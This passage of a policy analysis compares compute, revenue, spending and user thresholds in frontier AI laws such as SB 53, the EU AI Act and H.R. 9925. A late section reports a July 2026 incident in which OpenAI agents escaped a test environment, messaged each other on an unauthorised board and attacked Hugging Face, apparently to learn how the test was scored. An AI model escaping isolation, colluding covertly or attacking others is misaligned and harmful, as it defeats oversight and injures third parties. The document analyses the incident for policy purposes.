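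Developers can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes very little computing. The Commission adds up the training compute behind both, so merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations produces one of 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. Many merges combine variants of a single base model, so it would make sense to count the shared base only once. Under SB 53, a merged model is arguably a material modification of either parent, but it is unclear from the text whether the other parent's compute counts.

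### The Commission's 10^23 indicator

The AI Act's basic documentation and copyright duties apply to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by their generality, without a compute threshold. The European Commission presumes a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or text-prompted images or video.

The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 operations, which it considered typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the formula above, such a model reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The eight models the Commission examined ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original examples, built by non-commercial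 researchers, didn't represent the models the Act should cover.

The threshold of 10^23 operations is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech exceeds it, but isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if it is unusually capable. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations and another 126 that might be. More than a third of the candidates were therefore uncertain, even at this low threshold.

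The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has said it will base enforcement on its own reading of the Act.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Suppose a hospital software company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the company contributed only 0.005 percent of them. The company isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, which counts the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. H.R. 9925 leaves out those words and covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model "using" enough computing power. The most sensible reading is that the entity must have used that much itself, but SB 53's wording is clearer.

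Under a separate European Commission test, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For example, training the 49-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 8.8 × 10^24 operations. Another company would normally have to train it on more than 10 trillion additional tokens to become a provider. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies will become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

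A modifier that passes the threshold has limited duties if the original model wasn't in the systemic-risk category. It has to document its modification and the data it used, but not reconstruct the original model's history. If the original was in that category, the modified model is too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

The European Commission also provides fallback thresholds for a modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. If a model without systemic risk took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 before becoming a provider. A modifier that can't find out or estimate the figure becomes a provider after using about one ninetieth as much compute, so it can take on legal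 duties because the original developer kept the figure secret.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just above 10^25. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company has added less than a third of the original compute. Neither company has used 10^25 operations itself, and the second wouldn't count as a provider under the indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks, and the Commission could still argue that it did.

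### Who can check the count

Developers count their own training compute. In the EU, a provider notifying the European Commission that a model has reached 10^25 floating-point operations must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it. A provider that predicts it will stay below the threshold doesn't have to submit anything, but the Commission expects it to keep monitoring its total, including compute from any training after release.

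The Commission can check a provider's compute figure by demanding documents. Its AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission also has a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An employee who has seen the training logs is probably the person most likely to expose a false count.

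The California legislature recognized the difficulty of outside verification when it wrote SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists "external verifiability" among the factors for reviewing the law's definitions.

The state laws don't make developers publish their compute, so outsiders mostly rely on estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch uses a developer's published figure where there is one, and otherwise applies the two formulas to whatever the developer has disclosed. When that isn't enough, it infers the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. The weakness of this last method for law enforcement is that it would overestimate the compute of a developer that had found a way to get the same scores with less.

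Epoch AI's *AI Models* database labels each record by its uncertainty. "Confident" means the estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Epoch AI treats these ranges as 90 percent confidence intervals, so the true value should fall outside the range for about one estimate in ten. The table shows which estimates are too close to 10^26 to tell whether the model is above it.

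| Source of the estimate | Error margin | Estimates that leave the answer in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, using the Commission's margin | 30 percent | 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | Factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is a frontier model under the state laws if that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, since the true figure would be at least 1.7 × 10^26. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 10, the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's main compute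 figure can also omit training that the laws count, because Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and a year later there was still no larger known training run. Public estimates of training compute have become scarce for closed models released in 2026, because developers rarely disclose the parameters, training tokens or chip-hours needed for the formulas. Other companies may have passed 5 × 10^26 operations without saying so, or may have used their computing power for other things.

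Outsiders know more about a company's total number of chips than about how much computing went into a particular model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation and the Commission's peak speed, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in under two days. OpenAI could therefore easily have trained a model above the threshold, but a regulator would need the company's training records to tell whether a particular model is above it.

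## Does training compute track risk, and how fast does a fixed number go out of date?

Even an exact count of training operations helps a regulator only if models above the threshold are more likely to be dangerous than those below it. The evidence shows that compute is loosely correlated with ability, and more loosely with danger. Training methods also improve so quickly that an ability that takes 10^26 operations today may take a tenth as many within a year or two.

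### The case for a first filter

More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to this relationship. A model with lower loss is usually more capable, and a more capable model is usually riskier, because people can misuse it for worse purposes and will rely on it in more places.

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and acknowledge exceptions at every step. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls gradually. The harm an ability does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, which compute doesn't measure.

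They recommend using training compute anyway, because the alternatives come too late or are too easy to manipulate. A developer can't test for dangerous abilities until it has a trained model, and it could pick convenient tests or train the model to do badly on them. Training compute is harder to manipulate, because a developer that cuts it without improving its methods gets a worse model. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design.

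Heim and Koessler considered effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for better methods. A model that took 10^25 operations but matched an older model that took 4 × 10^25 would count as 4 × 10^25. They advised regulators against using it for now, because researchers don't agree on which test should define "matched", and publishing the figure could expose a company's trade secrets.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also treat the threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination and want regulators to be able to update it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

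The state frontier laws mostly fit this advice, since they require disclosure and don't forbid releases. If a law covers a harmless model, the developer mainly has to do paperwork, though Illinois also requires an audit if the developer is large.

Missing a dangerous model could be worse, especially under H.R. 9925. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model under the bill, so the Secretary couldn't use this emergency power on it, however dangerous it turned out to be.

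### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence was that small models were catching up to larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion.

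These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they measure parameters, not training compute. Under the six-operations formula, a model one-tenth the size takes as much compute if it trains on ten times as much text. Comparing models from different years also mixes the effects of size and better methods. Hooker was right that methods had improved, but a regulator could respond by updating the threshold.

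Hooker's criticism of the numbers themselves is harder to answer. Scaling laws predict loss, but legislators worry about particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, which are much harder to forecast. Many scaling laws are based on fewer than 100 models. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of a higher or lower figure. Hooker also pointed out that two models with the same compute can differ greatly in risk if only one has had safety training.

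Heim and Koessler replied that her essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. If training compute is used only to select models for a closer look, it doesn't have to predict each model's abilities precisely. That answers the point about safety training, since the closer look should reveal that training. But the argument doesn't justify any particular threshold, and one set in the wrong place will still select the wrong models.

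Transformer replied differently, arguing that although small models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. Whether that pattern still holds matters a great deal for the thresholds, and the shift to reinforcement learning has made it less certain.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, drew on Hooker's essay and warned that thresholds could divert safety staff from present-day harms. Cohere develops models, including Command R and Aya 23, two of the small models that Hooker praised. It therefore had a commercial interest in the argument, although this doesn't make the argument wrong.

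Both sides were writing in 2024, when no developer had officially reported a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so their arguments about how that threshold would work were predictions.

### What newer data show

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that differences in training compute explained 32 percent of the variation in benchmark performance across 809 language models. Among 122 models from major developers, the figure was 45 percent. Improvements in methods that all developers shared explained another 3 to 10 percent, and the rest came from differences between developers and between individual models.

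A variable that explains a third to a half of the variation can serve as a coarse filter, separating models trained with 10^23 operations from models trained with 10^26, a thousandfold difference. The state laws also treat a model at 8 × 10^25 completely differently from one at 1.2 × 10^26. Compute is much less useful for separating those two, because the developer's skill could easily outweigh the difference in compute.

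The study measured benchmark scores, which are an imperfect guide to danger. A model can do well on mathematics and reading tests without being much help to someone planning a cyberattack. Compute therefore probably explains less than 32 percent of the risk.

### Two ways for a threshold to be wrong

A compute threshold can cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Raising it makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Pistillo and colleagues cite a prediction by the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock that compute thresholds will become "both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after being implemented".

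Hooker noted that the protein model xTrimoPGLM used about six times the Biden executive order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, yet did not seem clearly riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) addresses the opposite error, in which a threshold misses a risky model. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The paper argues that the European Commission could still classify it as a systemic-risk model, using its power to designate models below the threshold. No American state has this power. A state would have to change its law to cover ESM3, and lowering the general threshold a hundredfold would also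 cover many ordinary language models.

Heim and Koessler doubted that any compute threshold suits biological models. Researchers know little about how these models improve with scale, data quality matters more, and specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous tools would also cover many small laboratories.

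### Better training methods

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better model designs, better data and better training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a tenth of the compute is enough is:

Years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took a level of ability, found the first model known to have reached it, and then looked for later models that reached it with less compute than any before. Where at least three models set such records, it fitted a trend line. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data.

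The table applies the formula to five rates within that range, for an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations are enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |

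If the compute needed to train a model with this ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, developers could build one below a fixed threshold of 10^26 almost at once, and after two years they would need barely more than the European threshold. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, they would need less than the European threshold after ten months.

The highest estimates of yearly efficiency gains may be exaggerated. If the first model to reach some level used an unusually wasteful amount of compute, later models will look like a breakthrough. A small model distilled from a larger one also seems very efficient if the figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* found that shared improvements in methods made each operation 7.5 times as effective across all the periods it compared, which is less than the *Rosetta Stone* median for a single year.

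*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether a single yearly rate can describe efficiency gains. It traces 88 percent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that help more as compute increases. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the scale of the models and on which older model is the reference. A developer working with 10^23 operations may gain much less from them than one working with 10^26, so an ability may reach small laboratories more slowly than the table suggests. Efficiency would also improve more slowly if the largest training runs stopped growing.

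Better training methods mainly cause a fixed threshold to miss dangerous models trained with less compute. They don't make models trained with more than 10^26 operations less dangerous, and a developer that uses 10^26 operations in 2028 will probably get a more capable model than one that used the same amount in 2025.

How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. A fixed threshold can keep alerting the government to new dangers for years, as long as the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most compute. For example, the first model able to help a novice make a pathogen would be above the threshold, so its developer would have to publish a risk assessment, and the government would have some warning before models trained with less compute could do the same. But if the law is meant to bind every developer whose model has that ability, the threshold fails as soon as models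 below it can also help.

Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would require the regulator to supervise far more developers, most of them with fewer staff to do the paperwork. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. At Clark's 2024 prices, a training run of that size costs about $2 million, not counting failed runs, which is an amount many startups and some universities can afford. Heim and Koessler point out that society may have learned to defend itself against older capabilities by then, in which case the threshold wouldn't need to fall as fast as efficiency improves.

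### Reinforcement learning and inference

Compute thresholds date from a time when developers spent nearly all of a model's training compute on predicting text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as this first stage, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They recommended leaving fine-tuning compute out of the total, but the laws count it. That now looks like the better choice, because developers have since moved much more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

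Counting compute spent on reinforcement learning doesn't fully solve the problem, because each operation may improve the model by a different amount than one spent on predicting text. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable, so a threshold between their compute totals would have covered only the weaker model.

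OpenAI would still have been a frontier developer under the state laws because of GPT-4.5. But the laws require transparency reports and incident reports for *frontier models*, so those requirements would not have covered GPT-5. This is one reason some proposals attach duties to the company as a whole.

Training-compute thresholds leave out almost all inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A model can use more inference by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked executive order mentions inference. It lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: using extra inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance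 of AI Compute* (2026) warns that inference can change a model's risks with no additional training.

A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens. Ten thousand attempts of that length at the same problem take about 10^19 operations, or 3.4 hours on one H100 chip at the speed Clark assumed, and cost roughly $7. Writing text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real price might be several times higher, but almost anyone could still afford it. The person paying might be a user whom none of the frontier laws covers.

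Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets the answer right and someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that performance often levels off, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. On one reasoning benchmark, however, scores were still rising after a 10,000-fold increase. Ord concludes that inference threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute, because extra inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it.

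Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Pistillo and colleagues give a range of 5 to 30 and suggest lowering the threshold to leave a safety margin. To catch every model that these improvements could raise to the level of an unimproved model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have to be 2 × 10^25 if the gain is 5-fold and about 3.3 × 10^24 if it is 30-fold.

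Heim and Koessler were less worried, because developers of the largest models use the same techniques, and some techniques work better on larger models. The ranking of models might therefore stay roughly the same even as all of them improve. A compute threshold would then still identify the most capable models, but it would be less reliable for identifying every model with a specific dangerous ability, since a smaller model with enough inference compute could reach that ability too.

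Adding inference to the legal count would be difficult because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know before release. Ord tentatively suggests a two-part threshold that would cover systems above 10^26 operations of initial training and some systems above a lower figure. Drafters would then have to define which smaller systems count, probably by how they use inference, and a developer would find this harder to predict than its training compute.

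### More models above the line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 operations and two had taken more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
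| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They started with the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 percent would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in data from 2017 to 2023.

The growth rate is partly a matter of judgement. Kumar and Manning had two estimates, 3.4 times a year from one source and 6.3 from the historical data, and gave the lower one three times as much weight. Their database included only notable models, which probably made the forecasts too low. On the other hand, they counted models released only in China, which European and American law may never cover.

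Developers now disclose so little that the forecast is hard to compare with what has happened since, but the largest known run provides a partial check. Kumar and Manning noted that the training compute of leading models had been growing four to five times a year. Growth at that rate from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025 would have produced a run of at least 2 × 10^27 by July 2026, but Epoch AI knew of none larger than Grok 4's. Either growth slowed or the larger runs were secret. If growth slowed, the forecast for 10^26 may be too high, although many companies could still pass 10^26 without setting a record.

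More models don't necessarily mean more regulated companies. If the same five to ten American firms trained all 81 models, each would have trained 8 to 16. A company writes one frontier AI framework for all its frontier models, so its burden would grow more slowly than the number of models. It would still have to write a transparency report for each release and, in Europe, submit a notification for each model that reaches the threshold.

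Cheaper hardware would also bring new companies over the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024 and cited evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $10 million in 2030, though the lower price wouldn't change what the resulting model could do.

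As the number of covered models grows, the law tends to cover harmless ones by mistake. The first models at 10^26 were at the frontier, and nobody could be sure what they would do. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, by mid-2028 they would use about 300 times as much compute as a model at 10^26. Regulators would by then have years of experience with models near 10^26, and if these had caused no serious harm, there would be little reason to keep asking for reports on new ones. But if they had proved dangerous, the growing number would be a reason to hire more regulators and keep the threshold where it was.

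### Who can change the number

California, the European Union and H.R. 9925 provide different ways to update their compute thresholds.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Department of Technology | European Commission | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who decides | State legislature | Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Under Secretary |
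| Direction | Up or down | Up or down | Up only |
| Timing | Recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | When necessary to reflect the state of the art | Review at least every two years |

California's annual recommendations should at least keep legislators considering the threshold, but they have no effect until the legislature passes a bill. SB 53 was signed in September and took effect the following January. On the same timetable, a recommendation made on 1 January 2027 would change the threshold a year later. By then, the compute needed for a given ability might have fallen by a factor of 2 to 16. A change in California also wouldn't alter the thresholds in New York and Illinois, so the three laws could stop covering the same developers.

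The European Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation, by adopting a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect technological developments, but gives no formula or schedule. *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September 2026.

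The AI Act gives reasons both to raise and to lower its compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve. But the Commission must also consider algorithmic improvements, which would normally be a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler think the Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" may rest on a misunderstanding, since cheaper computing lets more companies cross the threshold without making their models more dangerous.

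The Commission's power to reclassify individual models, in either direction, also makes an outdated number less damaging in Europe than in the United States.

Section 3(f) of H.R. 9925 lets the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the bill's financial thresholds. The official must choose the level best calculated to cover models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out those that don't, taking into account efficiency, development costs, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned. The law would require a published decision at least every two years on whether an increase is warranted. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final regulation and would apply only to later obligations. (The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published prints the figure as "10✖26", which would literally be 260 operations,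 but the summary makes clear that it means 10^26.)

The Under Secretary could therefore correct only one of the two errors. Suppose better methods let developers build a model with dangerous cyber abilities using 3 × 10^25 operations. The criteria in section 3(f) would support a lower threshold, since they mention algorithmic efficiency and require the threshold to cover models that present catastrophic risk. But the Under Secretary couldn't adopt one, so Congress would have to amend the law.

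There is a reasonable case for allowing only increases. A company below the threshold could plan without worrying that an official might suddenly regulate it, and Congress would keep control over any expansion of the law. Heim and Koessler also expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn which models are safe. However, they think better methods may require lowering it, and they recommend that regulators consider an update at least every couple of months. A review every two years that can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged falls well short of that.

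A fixed schedule still has some value. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval. The same article suggests letting an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards, because AI develops quickly. H.R. 9925 instead requires the ordinary rulemaking procedure, followed by the 180-day delay. The delay does little harm when the threshold is being raised, since it only keeps some harmless models covered for another six months.

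A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker proposed covering the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with measures of performance and risk. Kumar and Manning examined a simpler rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan for the workload.

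A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models stable, but not necessarily the risk. If someone trained a model with 10^28 operations, Kumar and Manning's rule would exclude every new model below 10^27, even if models at that level could already help people build weapons. Developers would also find it harder to tell in advance whether the law covered them, because that would depend on what their competitors had trained. Under Hooker's percentage rule, many new small models would expand the list of covered models even if the largest models stayed the same. Heim and Koessler would therefore let regulators adjust even an automatic threshold. Under section 3(f), an official who had raised the American threshold too far might not be able to lower it again, since the bill doesn't specify whether repealing an increase would restore the old number.

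## What do revenue, spending and user thresholds catch that compute does not?

Revenue, spending and user thresholds can cover a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations. They also go out of date more slowly. Inflation usually lowers the dollar's value by a few percent a year, while the compute needed for a given ability may halve in a year or fall much faster. But none of these thresholds measures danger, and each misses some companies that a compute threshold would catch.

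### What the numbers stand for

Revenue is a rough measure of a company's ability to pay for compliance. A company that takes in $500 million a year can hire people to write safety reports, while one that takes in $2 million might have to pull engineers off its product. Revenue is also fairly easy to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers revenue for another reason. a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* argues that revenue shows when a product has reached the market and people are using it, while the total cost of training is nearly impossible to measure because developers fine-tune open models and combine components that others built. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* adds that small teams now build costly models, so a test based on compute or training cost won't separate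 startups from large companies. a16z is right about small teams, though it invests in startups that would benefit from a revenue test.

Revenue is a poor measure of the resources of a laboratory funded by investors. A laboratory that has raised $3 billion and has no product can afford an auditor much more easily than a software company with $20 million in sales.

Spending on AI development measures the scale of a company's research. It includes salaries, failed runs and experiments, which the usual compute counts leave out, and it doesn't depend on how the company divides its computing among models. Spending is harder to verify than revenue because someone has to decide, for example, how much of a data centre's cost belongs to research and how much to serving customers.

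The number of users measures how many people a fault in a model could reach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from Newsom's expert group, lists this among the things that training compute does not measure, since compute does not reflect how people distribute and adopt a model.

### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment paper that counted five to ten American frontier firms, gives the fullest argument for "entity-based" scope, in which duties attach to a company because of its size or activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often have to use proxies, but they argue that a property of a single model is a bad proxy.

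Their main example is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It relied on reinforcement learning and extra computing at the time of use, rather than the large increase in training compute over GPT-4 that many people had expected from OpenAI's next frontier model. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

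They also expect compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, legislators have to decide whether all the computing it does for customers counts as training. A covered model might also discover a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Legislators would then have to decide whether the first model's compute counts towards the second's, and different states might decide differently.

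Some risks don't come from any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology, paired with a much weaker model that has it. A law that assesses each model separately could miss this risk.

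They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise the bank behind a financial product because the product can become risky overnight if the bank fails. They can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system needs continuous attention, as a bank does, because people keep finding new ways to attack it.

Their sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It has no compute or revenue test. They expect the spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

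The approach would also change what companies disclose. The state laws require a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so someone has to decide when a modified model counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in the systems they are training, storing or using. Companies would also report any major decision likely to increase those abilities or risks substantially, regardless of what they call the resulting system.

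SB 53 uses compute to select developers, but its framework covers matters such as internal governance and the security of model weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a hybrid like this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute test.

### Objections to entity-based scope

Thresholds based on the developer could miss important players, as the California expert group had warned a month earlier. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models.

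Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this objection. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law that covered only the biggest spenders wouldn't be enough. They say they have no very good answer for that situation, and suggest investing heavily in defending infrastructure. They still think the leading firms would need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would pose new or more severe risks.

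A fixed spending threshold also becomes less reliable over time, much as a fixed compute threshold does. Better training methods and cheaper chips lower the cost of reaching a given ability, so more capable developers gradually fall below the threshold. Even if the list of companies that spend $1 billion a year changes slowly, what a company can build for $900 million changes quickly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could follow the leading developers fairly easily because progress depended on huge amounts of scarce computing and energy. If progress depends less on scale, spending will also become a weaker way to identify those developers.

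Whether to use revenue, spending and user thresholds depends on the law's purpose, as it does with compute. They can give early warning if new dangers appear first at the richest companies, but they won't cover everyone who can build a system with a particular dangerous ability.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to order a definition of frontier models based on abilities relevant to the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. A spending test doesn't have this problem, because it applies regardless of what a company knows about its models' abilities.

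A law could also use several thresholds and cover any developer that meets at least one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests this for deciding which systems need audits, with one test for general ability and others for particular kinds of risk. A narrow biological model could then qualify without being expensive or general-purpose. But more companies would have to check whether they are covered.

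### A model that escaped before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company. Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape as a reason for H.R. 9925 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A person who did the same things might have committed several felonies, according to a Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

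The target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its own investigation that month. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

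The harm occurred before the system was released, so a duty that began at release would have come too late. A threshold based on a product's users would not have covered the system. The incident also weakens a16z's argument that revenue identifies the companies whose products affect the world, because an unreleased system with no customers affected another company. But a company-wide revenue test would still have covered OpenAI, which earns a great deal from other products.

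The number of agents also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan, who had questioned whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. How the company isolated its agents and monitored their messages also mattered, and neither is a property of a model.

But the incident doesn't show that money is a better trigger than compute. SB 53 covers a developer from the moment it begins to train a frontier model, and large developers must already report on risks from internal use. The weak point in July was the state laws' definition of an incident, which includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury. If it caused neither, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only under another category, such as deception of the developer.

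H.R. 9925 counts any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the bill had been law and its reporting system in operation, the 72-hour reporting period would have started no later than 20 July, when OpenAI reached its conclusion. The report would have been due by 23 July, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. This assumes that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

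Legislators can't use one incident at OpenAI to decide where to set a threshold, because almost any threshold would cover one of the richest AI companies. The July attack also happened during a test of hacking ability, the kind of test a safety law should encourage. A law that penalised every failure during testing might lead companies to test less. Prompt, confidential reporting carries less of this risk, and the attack is good evidence that such reporting shouldn't wait until a model is released.

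### H.R. 9925's three tiers

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts frontier developers into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
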